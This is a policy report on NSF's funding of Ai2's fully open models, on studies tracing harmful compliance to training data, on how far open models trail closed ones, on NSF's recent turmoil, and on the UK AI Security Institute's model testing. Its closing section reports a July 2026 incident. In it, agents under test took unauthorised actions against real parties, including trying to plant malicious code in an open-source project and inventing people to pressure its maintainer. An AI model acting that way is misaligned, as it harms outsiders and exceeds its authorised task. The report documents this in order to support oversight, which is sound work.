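NSF funds AI models as well as the computers used to study them. Ai2 (2025) announced on 14 August that NSF and NVIDIA would fund it to build "truly open" models for science. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. NSF is contributing $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million, for a total of $152 million. Ai2 publishes its main models' weights along with the training data, the code and intermediate versions saved during training. Most other developers of open models publish little more than the weights.

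### The Allen Institute's project

The project, Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), runs under a cooperative agreement, like the NAIRR Operations Center. Noah Smith of Ai2 and the University of Washington leads it, and the award also funds researchers at the universities of Washington, Hawaii at Hilo, New Hampshire and New Mexico. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), the project's own computers began running in May 2026, about nine months after the award. They use NVIDIA chips, and Ai2 manages them with the cloud company Cirrascale. NSF got a working model-building operation fairly quickly, largely because Ai2 already had the staff and had been releasing models for years.

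The $152 million budget is small by industry standards, since GPT-4 alone reportedly cost over $100 million. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82 per cent of a training effort. At that ratio, if Ai2 spent the whole budget on a single model, it would have about $27 million for the final version. Ai2 also uses this figure to argue for openness, saying that a company that keeps its exploratory work secret forces other laboratories to repeat it.

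By early December 2026, Ai2 had released many models. Olmo 3, its main language model, appeared in November 2025 with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Ai2 credits OMAI with supporting Molmo 2, which analyses images and video, and Olmo Hybrid, a language model that in some cases needs only about half as much training data as earlier ones. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five small models for studying how abilities develop during training. A day later, *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presented a research assistant, and the day after that Ai2 released MolmoWeb 2, which operates a web browser.

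These models are good for their size but well short of the frontier. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by a member of the Olmo team, calls the larger Olmo 3 the best base model with 32 billion parameters. A base model has not yet been trained to follow instructions. An August 2025 study in *Open-weight models*, a collection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. If Olmo 3 was near the top of that class, it may have been up to about a year behind the best closed models when it was released.

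### What each kind of release lets outsiders check

A company usually lets outsiders query its closed model through an interface. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that testers often cannot confirm which version of the model they are using, or whether it behaves the same way for ordinary customers. The company can also monitor the tests and withdraw access. Outsiders can check more about a model when its developer publishes more of it.

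| What the developer provides | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| An interface | How the model answers questions, for as long as the company allows it |
| Weights | Whether a result holds on exactly the same model, what happens inside the model, and how well its safeguards survive further training |
| Intermediate versions | When in training a behaviour appeared |
| Training data | Which examples probably taught the behaviour, and whether the model had seen the test questions before |
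| Code and training settings | Whether the behaviour disappears when someone changes the data and trains the model again |

Tan and colleagues argue that without the training data and methods, outsiders cannot verify safety claims and can only observe a model's outputs. This is slightly too strong, because researchers with the weights can also study the model's internal calculations. But they cannot see what caused those calculations or repeat the training with one thing changed.

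Few developers release fully open models, with their training data and code. In September 2026 IFM, an Abu Dhabi institute, released six with up to 375 billion parameters, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. NSF is therefore not the only possible source of such models, and IFM's largest has more than ten times as many parameters as the larger Olmo 3 model.

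### Tracing faults to the training data

Two safety studies in 2026 relied on Ai2's preference data. Developers use such data late in training to teach a model to favour the better of two responses to the same request. This makes models more helpful but can also teach them things nobody intended.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2. Ai2 had assembled the model's 378,341 preference pairs automatically, using 20 models to write responses and GPT-4o to grade them. Before preference training, the model almost never complied with the harmful requests in the study. Afterwards, it complied 7.6 per cent of the time when the request came with a harmless extra instruction. Standard safety tests could easily miss this because they usually present harmful requests on their own.

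To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's internal calculations for the two responses in each training pair. They ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between those calculations matched the change in the model's behaviour. In many of the top pairs, GPT-4o had wrongly preferred a response that complied to one that refused. They then removed the top 30,000 pairs, about 8 per cent of the total, and repeated the preference training. The rate of harmful responses fell from 7.6 to 2.9 per cent, whereas removing 30,000 random pairs lowered it only to 6.7 per cent. Swapping the labels on the top pairs cut the rate to 1.7 per cent but made the model somewhat worse at maths. Removing all the data from four of the 20 source models cut it the most, to 1.2 per cent, without harming the maths score.

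In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such faults before training. The work came from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and used Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3. Their method picks out concepts that are more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones. In theory, preference training multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If the reward is a sum of scores for separate concepts, their effects multiply. Suppose training doubles the odds of clear responses and triples the odds of compliant ones. The odds of a response that is both, relative to one that is neither, then increase sixfold. If the developer cancels the score for compliance, only the doubling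 for clarity remains. The calculation assumes that the concepts are independent, but real concepts often are not.

Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports that the dataset contained 260,000 pairs and that the predictions closely matched what the model learned (R² = 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit). According to Ai2 (2026), Goodfire found that preference training had improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, partly because some pairs rewarded compliance. Goodfire also found that the training had made Olmo more willing to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change no evaluator would have thought to test for.

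Outsiders can sometimes find a fault in a closed model, but they have trouble explaining it. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses only a model's answers to find odd behaviours, such as rejecting true facts when a question has a particular format. They needed a second tool, which works on the training data, to trace these behaviours to their source.

It is unclear how far these methods will generalise. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes similar experiments on Olmo, which relied on the same open data. The experiments used several ranking methods, including some based on Goodfire's. Removing the suspect examples often worked no better than removing random ones, and sometimes it worked worse. These experiments covered broad behaviours and a different stage of training, so tracing may work best for narrow faults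 with an obvious cause, such as wrong labels.

Ai2 released Olmo 2 before NSF made its award, so the first study is evidence for full openness but not for NSF's spending. Some companies may run the same experiments on their own closed models, but outsiders could not repeat them.

### The cost of publishing weights

Ai2 trains some of its models to refuse harmful requests. The largest version of MolmoWeb 2 refused 95.5 per cent of them on one test, up from 61.9 per cent before Ai2 added examples of refusals to its training, according to Mynavi News' *Ai2、ブラウザ操作AI「MolmoWeb 2」公開* (2026). Ai2 based those examples on the kinds of request in the test, so the figure may overstate how often the model refuses other harmful requests. It also applies only to the model as Ai2 published it, because anyone with the weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Ai2 cannot recall the copies, and it has no equivalent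 of the key that users of a published cipher can change.

The best recent evidence that open models can be dangerous comes from models much stronger than Ai2's. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open models on cyberattack tasks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did best and matched closed models released a few months earlier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found open models' safeguards easy to bypass and warned that defenders would have less time to prepare. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyberattacks when it was released, but well behind the best closed American models.

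In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the next version, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Each attack cost about $1,000, so an attacker would need little money, though presumably some skill.

Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Neither counts the attacks caused or prevented, so the net effect is unknown. Ai2's current models probably add little to the danger,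 because anyone who wants to misuse an open model can already download a stronger one.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the frontier model of the time was not significantly better. The lag is six months if the open model must score higher than the closed model.

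Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how the rules differ. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025. Kimi was therefore at least five months behind under the stricter rule. Epoch's margins of error for the two scores overlap considerably, so the looser rule could treat the models as level.

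Four months is probably too low. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot train for, and that companies do not always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that some hosting firms may run open models badly, which would make the gap on private tests look too large.

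Estimates for cyberattacks are similar. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on longer tasks, a lag of four to seven months. The institute's earlier tests had shown a lag of six to ten months. In October, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The lag seems to be between four and eight months, but no one has shown that it is the same for other dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a pathogen.

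### What withholding a public model would buy

If a public laboratory keeps its model's weights secret, it delays the day when anyone can download a model that good. The length of the delay depends on what others have released. Suppose open models trail the closed frontier by four months. Withholding a model a year behind the frontier causes no delay, because better open models already exist. Withholding a model two months behind delays public access by about two months, and withholding one that matches the best closed models delays it by about four. If the lag is actually seven months, those delays become five and seven months.

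A laboratory that withholds every new model keeps freely available AI a few months behind its own. These delays do not accumulate from one model to the next, and they do not prevent any ability from spreading. They help only if someone uses the time to prepare. Software companies could use a closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good one, although a hospital with old equipment may not install the fixes in time. A few months would help much less against a new biological threat, since vaccines usually take longer than that to develop and distribute.

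The answer changes if the public effort builds the most capable model. Its lead over other laboratories then adds to the delay gained by withholding the weights. If it is six months ahead of every company, the delay might be ten months instead of four. It could be longer still, because open developers catch up partly by learning from closed models, for instance by training on their answers, and they could not do this with a model that few outsiders were allowed to use. Publishing the weights would immediately give everyone the most capable model in the world, including companies and governments that could not have built it. A fully open release would also show them how to build the next one.

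A public laboratory could publish its smaller models in full immediately and hold back the largest until open models elsewhere had caught up. This would slow researchers little. Xiao and Aranguri's paper appeared about a year after Olmo 2, and Goodfire's about seven months after Olmo 3. Chosen outsiders could examine the large model in the meantime. But the laboratory would need to measure regularly how far open models elsewhere lagged behind its own in each dangerous ability, and if it were far ahead, it might have to wait a long time.

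OMAI's promise of full openness is reasonable for models of Olmo's present size. Future models may be larger, since Ai2 released new software in October 2026 for training larger ones. NSF committed to this openness when it made the award, before anyone could test the models. Under the cooperative agreement, NSF could probably still require safety tests before each release without changing the rest of the project.

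## NSF's speed, staffing and independence since 2025

NSF's director resigned in April 2025. A year later, the agency had lost its entire governing board and more than a third of its staff. A new president could fill the empty posts, but NSF also has much older weaknesses that would matter if it led a national AI effort. Its slow procedures and weak legal protection would remain until NSF or Congress changed them.

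### Decision times and fast-track grants

According to NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*, the average time from proposal to decision was between 5.6 and 5.9 months in fiscal years 2021 to 2024 and rose to 6.49 months in 2025. The target for 2026 and 2027 is six months. The increase over 2024 is about 19 days, which is small for a year in which so many staff left. But fiscal year 2025 ended that September, so the figure doesn't cover 2026. It also excludes the time applicants spend writing, which was five of the twelve months that the NAIRR Operations Center award took.

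NSF was at least as fast in the past as it is now. In fiscal year 2012 it decided 78 per cent of proposals within six months, beating its goal of 70 per cent (NSF 2013). Its goal is now 75 per cent, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*.

FASEB adds that NSF has trouble recruiting reviewers for small fields and for rapidly developing technologies. Frontier AI is both. Few people have trained the largest models, and most of them work for companies with a stake in what the government does. NSF plans to start by revising its conflict-of-interest rules. Looser rules would bring in more experts, but also more people who stand to gain from the decision.

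Most NSF applicants wait half a year and are then turned down. NSF funded 28 per cent of proposals in fiscal year 2020 and 26 per cent in 2021, according to its *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023). In fiscal year 2024 it evaluated about 40,000 proposals, collected nearly 188,000 reviews and made 11,000 awards. According to Joel Widder's *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026), the funding rate has since fallen to 19 per cent, and the President's budget request for 2027 would reduce it to 7 per cent. Widder has spent his career arguing for more NSF funding, but he also criticises the agency and its supporters.

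NSF can make RAPID awards for urgent work and EAGER awards for early, untested ideas without outside reviewers. RAPID proved useful in 2020, when a surge of grants for pandemic research helped raise NSF's total number of awards. Yet programme officers use both awards sparingly. In 2009 NSF's director, Arden Bement, urged them to spend up to 5 per cent of their budgets on the two combined, but the Good Science Project found that the share stayed below 3 per cent even in 2020. An earlier study had judged the awards' predecessor effective and underused. The Good Science Project could not explain why officers made so few of these awards.

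A RAPID award could pay a university group to test a newly released model, but not to build one. NSF designed its X-Labs programme for larger work by full-time research teams, but it is too new to judge by its results.

### The director, the staff and the board

Sethuraman Panchanathan resigned as director in April 2025. Brian Stone, the chief of staff, has performed the director's duties since then, and Higher Ed Dive reports that the deputy director's post is vacant too. Stone plans to leave at the end of 2026.

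In March 2026 President Trump nominated James O'Neill to direct NSF. O'Neill, a technology investor, had been deputy secretary of HHS and acting head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). He would be the first director who was neither a scientist nor an engineer. A Senate committee scheduled a vote on him for 18 November without holding a hearing, and two Democratic senators asked for a hearing first, according to FedScoop's *Senate Democrats demand hearing for NSF director pick before committee vote*.

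The committee did not vote. Its Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, said O'Neill had not done enough at the CDC to stand up for science. He also thought O'Neill's part in the firing of the CDC's previous head raised doubts about how independent his judgement would be at NSF. The White House told FedScoop that it had not withdrawn the nomination and that O'Neill's long experience of financing new technologies made him highly capable. If the Senate has not confirmed him by 1 January 2027, NSF's leaders intend to work with the White House to choose another temporary head.

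Estimates of the staff losses vary. Widder puts them at roughly a third since January 2025, FABBS's *National Science Board Convenes* (2026) at over 35 per cent, and Rock-Torcivia's *Trump fired all 22 members of the NSF's advisory board* (2026) at 40 per cent by February 2026. NSF's leaders told the board that they had given priority to employees with expertise in AI and quantum science, so NSF's capacity to run AI programmes may have suffered less than the totals suggest. NSF was also preparing a plan to resume hiring. It took an average of 123 days to hire someone in 2025 and aims to reduce this to 80.

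The National Science Board approves NSF's largest awards, so it would normally have reviewed a national AI facility. On 24 April 2026 the White House dismissed all 22 members by email without giving a reason. An official later said that the powers Congress had given the board might need updating and that NSF's work continued uninterrupted, according to Black Enterprise's *Trump Fires Entire National Science Board, 'No Reason Was Given'*. Keivan Stassun, an astronomer and one of the dismissed members, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Critics blast Trump's purge of National Science Board* (2026) that nothing practical would now stop the administration from imposing its own budget and priorities. The seats were still empty in September.

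The board had itself recently recommended that NSF change how it works by recruiting more reviewers from industry and venture capital, putting more weight on economic and security benefits, and planning its awards across the whole agency so that it could respond faster. Much of this matches what the administration says it wants.

### Cancelled grants and unspent money

The administration began cancelling NSF grants in April 2025. NSF had cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants by January 2026, according to a *Nature* count cited in the Los Angeles Times commentary *Here are all the ways that Trump has tried to kill U.S. science research* (2026), which is sharply critical of the President.

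NSF has said in court that it picked out grants using hundreds of search terms from a 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz, which accused the agency of politicising science under President Biden. It did not assess each grant individually, weigh the researchers' losses or move the money to other projects, and it notified recipients by form letter. The terms quoted in Higher Ed Dive's *Ctrl+F* include "historically" and "biases", the latter a common technical term in statistics and machine learning. NSF did not specify which term had flagged which grant.

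Internal messages obtained by FedScoop indicate how quickly NSF was ending awards. On 23 April 2025 an NSF official wrote that DOGE's representative had identified 500 awards. By then NSF had ended 406 and was reviewing a list of 782. The next day the chief operating officer warned colleagues that a DOGE list included many awards from programmes that Congress required NSF to run. A list from the Florida governor's office, which reached NSF through another department, named 12 NSF grants. The DOGE representative asked NSF to cancel any that were still active.

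The White House says that DOGE was advising agencies on how to carry out the President's order against diversity programmes. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director, signed a report that calls for grants to be based on merit, not political fashion. A word search cannot distinguish a weak proposal from a strong one, even if NSF under Biden had the political bias that its critics would say the cancellations corrected. In June 2025 a federal judge ordered the government to reinstate grants to University of California researchers who had sued.

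NSF also made only about 8,650 new awards in 2025, the fewest since 1985, according to Grant Witness' *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (2026). But its total spending on grants hardly changed that year, at about $8.17 billion, according to Briefly's *Science: Total NSF, NIH Funding Didn't Plunge in Fiscal 2025*.

NSF failed to distribute $1.4 billion, a fifth of its research budget, in fiscal year 2026, according to press reports summarised in UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research*. NSF employees had told the staff of Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, that the late budget had delayed grants. A shutdown had closed the government for about six weeks from 1 October 2025, and Congress did not pass NSF's budget until January. But an NSF spokesman later said that the agency had moved the money to priorities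 in line with the administration's. Two unnamed sources told the *New York Times* that these included AI and quantum computing.

Supporters of an NSF-led AI effort might welcome the shift, since it suggests that the government can find more than a billion dollars within NSF for a subject it favours, but a later administration could take the money away just as easily.

### The social science directorate and the 2027 budget

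On 3 April 2026, NSF announced that it would close its Directorate for Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences in fiscal year 2027. The directorate awards about $247 million a year, nearly two-thirds of all federal grants in these fields. It has since stopped inviting proposals for basic research, and NSF has reassigned almost all of the directorate's staff.

FABBS, two societies of psychologists and two university teachers sued on 9 November. They argue that NSF gave no official reason, did not consult the board and ignored laws that require it to support the social sciences. They also say, in a complaint quoted by Common Dreams, that the congressional report accompanying NSF's 2026 budget included an instruction not to cut the directorate by more than 5 per cent. A White House spokesperson had said in May that the administration wanted innovation driven by the "hard sciences", not by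 "ideologically-driven 'social sciences.'" Congress never established the directorate by statute, as Widder points out, so NSF could argue in its defence that it can support the social sciences without keeping the directorate.

The closure would weaken an AI effort by reducing research on how AI affects people. Computer scientists can test what a model does, but studies of its effects on workers, voters or children come largely from the fields this directorate funds. The plaintiffs list the use and effects of AI among the research topics that would lose funding.

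NSF's 2027 budget request, dated the same day as the closure, would cut the agency's funding by more than half, although Congress had rejected a 57 per cent cut for 2026 only a few months before. The House committee's bill contains a smaller cut, while the Senate committee proposed a modest increase, to $8.8 billion, on 12 November (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). By then Congress had enacted only a stopgap for 2027, which continues the 2026 level until 11 December.

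### Political appointees and the White House

In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, that gives political appointees a formal role in grant decisions. Agency heads must have senior appointees review new calls for proposals and discretionary awards to check that they serve the President's priorities. Outside experts may still advise the appointees, who must not routinely defer to that advice. The order also calls for grant terms that let an agency end an award "for convenience", without showing that the recipient has done anything wrong.

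Before the order, the people who could overrule NSF's outside reviewers were mostly staff scientists. An appointee now checks whether the research fits a political programme.

The rule that OMB proposed in May 2026 would write a similar system into the regulations for all federal grants. It drew nearly half a million comments, according to Lieberman (2026) in *Averting a Shutdown, Congress Punts Federal Spending Decisions to December*. Some Republicans also objected, including Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee. The stopgap law bars OMB from implementing the rule, or anything substantially similar, before 11 December. In September the White House considered a separate order that would have let appointees block NIH grants, but it backed away within days of Collins's protest, according to the law firm Akin in *OMB Reaches For Congress's Purse Strings But December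 Is Coming*.

Truman's veto of the first NSF bill showed that there is a respectable argument for political direction of science. Kratsios told the House science committee in July 2026 that the country should pursue large scientific projects for which only the government can assemble the resources. A national AI effort would be such a project, and few people would want anonymous reviewers alone to direct it.

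Decisions that nobody explains are harder to defend. At the same hearing, Lofgren displayed a chart that she said came from a source inside NSF. It showed the steps for approving a call for proposals, and one label read "Coordination with DOGE and WH take place outside of workflow", according to FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions*. The chart concerns the calls that NSF issues, so it does not disprove Kratsios's denial that the White House helps choose which proposals NSF funds. But anyone who controls those calls and the list of grants to end can change what gets studied without changing reviewers' ratings.

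When the NSA wanted a say over cryptography grants in 1977, NSF insisted on comments that applicants could read. Coordination "outside of workflow" would leave no such record, and a researcher who receives a form letter has no specific criticism to respond to.

This would most weaken outside scrutiny of a government AI model. A university group that found a serious fault in the model would need its next grant from officials serving the president who had promoted the model. If those officials could end the grant for convenience, the group might choose a safer topic from the start. None of the messages that FedScoop describes concerns AI safety, and both NAIRR and the Ai2 project have gone ahead under this administration. But the government did not yet have an AI product whose faults could embarrass it.

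### What predates 2025

NSF's figures from before 2025 support some of the complaints about having a science agency lead a national AI effort. Hiring took 143 days in 2023, longer than in 2025. NSF aims for every major construction project to meet its cost and schedule targets, but it missed that goal every year from 2021 to 2025. Only 40 per cent of the projects met both targets in 2021 and 2022. The goal is strict, because one delayed project is enough to miss it. The record has improved. In 2025, three of the four major projects met both targets, and all five medium-sized projects were on track. The people who build telescopes and detectors with NSF money seem to have kept working well while the agency's headquarters shrank.

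NSF's funding problems also predate 2025. Widder calculates that, after inflation, its 2026 budget is worth almost exactly what it was in 2006. Congress has authorised a doubling four times in about twenty years but has never provided the funds. If an Act put NSF in charge of a national AI effort, Congress could easily fail to fund that too.

The mass cancellations, the loss of staff and the empty board follow directly from decisions made since January 2025. The cause of the decline in partnerships is harder to identify. Contributions from industry and non-profit partners fell from $43.9 million in 2024 to $24.6 million in 2025, and new partnership agreements fell from 113 to 68. Companies may have lost confidence in NSF, or the agency may have had too few people left to negotiate with them.

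NSF has lost an independence that depended on presidents choosing not to use their power. The law has always let a president remove the director, and in 2012 Congress stopped requiring Senate confirmation for board members, which Widder thinks made it easier to dismiss the whole board. NSF's present staff could probably oversee a few more agreements like the one with Ai2. To run something many times larger, NSF would first have to hire people and persuade them that their work would survive a change in politics. Congress has shown that it can restrain the White House through spending laws, but an AI laboratory would need protection for many years, and the bar on the OMB rule lasts only about as long as the stopgap spending law.

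## The UK AI Security Institute

In 2023 the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) inside a civilian science ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its researchers test the most powerful AI models, often before companies release them, and advise ministers on the dangers. They do not build frontier models, so their record is evidence about testing these systems rather than leading their development. That record still bears directly on two of the critics' claims: that a science department would move too slowly for AI and that it could not handle secrets.

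### From task force to the Cabinet Office

The institute began in April 2023 as a task force with £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June, and in November ministers made it a permanent body called the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. It would study the most serious risks, but not bias or freedom of speech, according to *UK AI Security Institute established*, a notice from ADS, a trade association for defence and aerospace companies.

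DSIT planned to spend £66 million on the institute in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised a further £120 million in October 2026. CAISI, the American counterpart, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The institute's ordinary funding is about $80 million a year, less than the reported cost of GPT-4. That is far too little to compete with AI companies but enough to employ more than 100 technical staff. The institute's budget plan runs to 2030, which also makes those staff easier to keep than they would be under yearly appropriations like NSF's.

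The institute attracts these people partly by paying them more than other civil servants. Tech Nation's job advertisement *Cyber Security researcher* lists a top salary of £145,000, of which £68,770 is ordinary civil-service pay and the rest is a "technical talent allowance". The allowance roughly doubles the salary at most levels. Congress has given NSF a similar freedom to hire technical staff outside the usual pay scales, so the United States might not need a new law to adopt the British approach. Several of the institute's leaders came from AI companies. According to AISI, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister. They know the industry well, but they now evaluate their former employers' products.

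For secret work, the institute vets some of its staff and draws on expertise from the intelligence services. AISI tells applicants that some posts need no vetting. A Security Clearance usually requires two years' residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting, a stricter check, usually requires ten. One research post required a Security Clearance and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting, according to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In early 2026 the institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*.

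NSF depended on the NSA in the 1970s because it had no cryptographers of its own. AISI also relies on an intelligence agency, but it has enough specialists to assess an AI model itself. It vets people according to the post they will fill, so it can employ a newly arrived foreign researcher on open work while restricting classified material to a smaller group.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, the science ministry that housed the institute, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports him and his ministers. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) presents the move as part of a plan to run AI strategy from the centre of government. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Burnham broke up the whole ministry,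 so he was hardly judging how it had handled AI, but he wanted the institute close to him once AI became a priority.

In November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that they believed AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they were very uncertain. Burnham read out this conclusion to a committee of MPs and said he would seek an international agreement in 2027, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* in The Straits Times.

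### Access to unreleased models

AISI's work is the most developed example of structured access. Companies let the institute test models before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. The institute has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI this way, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. It can test open models without permission, and it has used such tests to estimate how far they lag behind closed ones.

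This arrangement can be fast. Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026, and the institute published its test results the same month. NSF takes about six months to decide on a typical proposal. The two tasks are very different, but the institute did not have to write a solicitation or wait for a review panel because its researchers were already on the payroll with their tests prepared.

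Companies take part voluntarily. In September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the government to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what companies had to report after an incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and would look at how to get near misses reported (Eastern Eye, *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*).

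A technology executive quoted in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* wants Britain to make transparency a condition of doing business there. That would protect the institute if a company stopped cooperating after a bad result. The argument for keeping cooperation voluntary is that companies have given the institute more than a cautious lawyer would advise, including models without their filters, and might provide only the required minimum under a legal duty. Britain would also find it hard to compel an American company to hand over a model it had not yet offered to British customers. The US government would have less trouble, since most leading developers are American.

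The institute publishes success rates, descriptions of its tests and the main reasons to doubt the results. In 2024 it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that developers could not prepare for its tests, and would leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat many of its tests or know what ministers learn that the public does not. The institute also publishes some findings late. In February 2026 it estimated that AI's abilities in cyberattacks were advancing much faster than it had thought in November, but it did not publish the estimate until May.

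### A simulated attack in 32 steps

One of the institute's hardest tests is The Last Ones, a simulated company computer network. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself, starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. Testers group the steps into nine milestones so that an agent gets credit for partial progress, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a paper that reuses data from the test. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

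In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview failed a second test, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. AISI noted that the model got stuck on the site's ordinary office computers, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

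A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a rise from three successes to six could easily be luck, but the first completion of Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

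Epoch AI explains that the early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at cyberattacks as GPT-5.5, and that Anthropic gave the much stronger April version to its selected customers. The institute's first published result therefore seems to describe a weaker model than the one those customers received. The institute updated its assessment within weeks, but only because Anthropic supplied the newer version. Outside testers who rely on a developer for access also need it to give them the same version its customers receive.

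The institute's simulated networks had no defenders and few defensive tools, and agents were not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once inside them, but said it could not tell how the model would do against good defences. Scores were still rising at the 100-million-token limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes.

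The institute soon found it harder to write sufficiently difficult tests than to run them. On a set of shorter cyber tasks, it estimates the length of task a model can complete, as METR does for software, but at 80 per cent reliability instead of 50. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, its estimate was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. By May, Mythos Preview was completing all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The institute had set the limit because the newest models otherwise succeeded too often for it to estimate a task length.

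### The incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents that the institute was testing acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute was using seven models in 122 runs to compare the kind of simulated network used in The Last Ones with a new one. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

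That means Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. These rates are poor estimates of how often such behaviour would happen elsewhere, partly because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because someone was alert. It does not know to what extent the agents understood that their targets were real.

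The agents reached the internet through access the institute had given them to download tools, not by breaking out of their test environment. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. It had judged this setup an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. The institute had not instructed the agents to leave outsiders alone.

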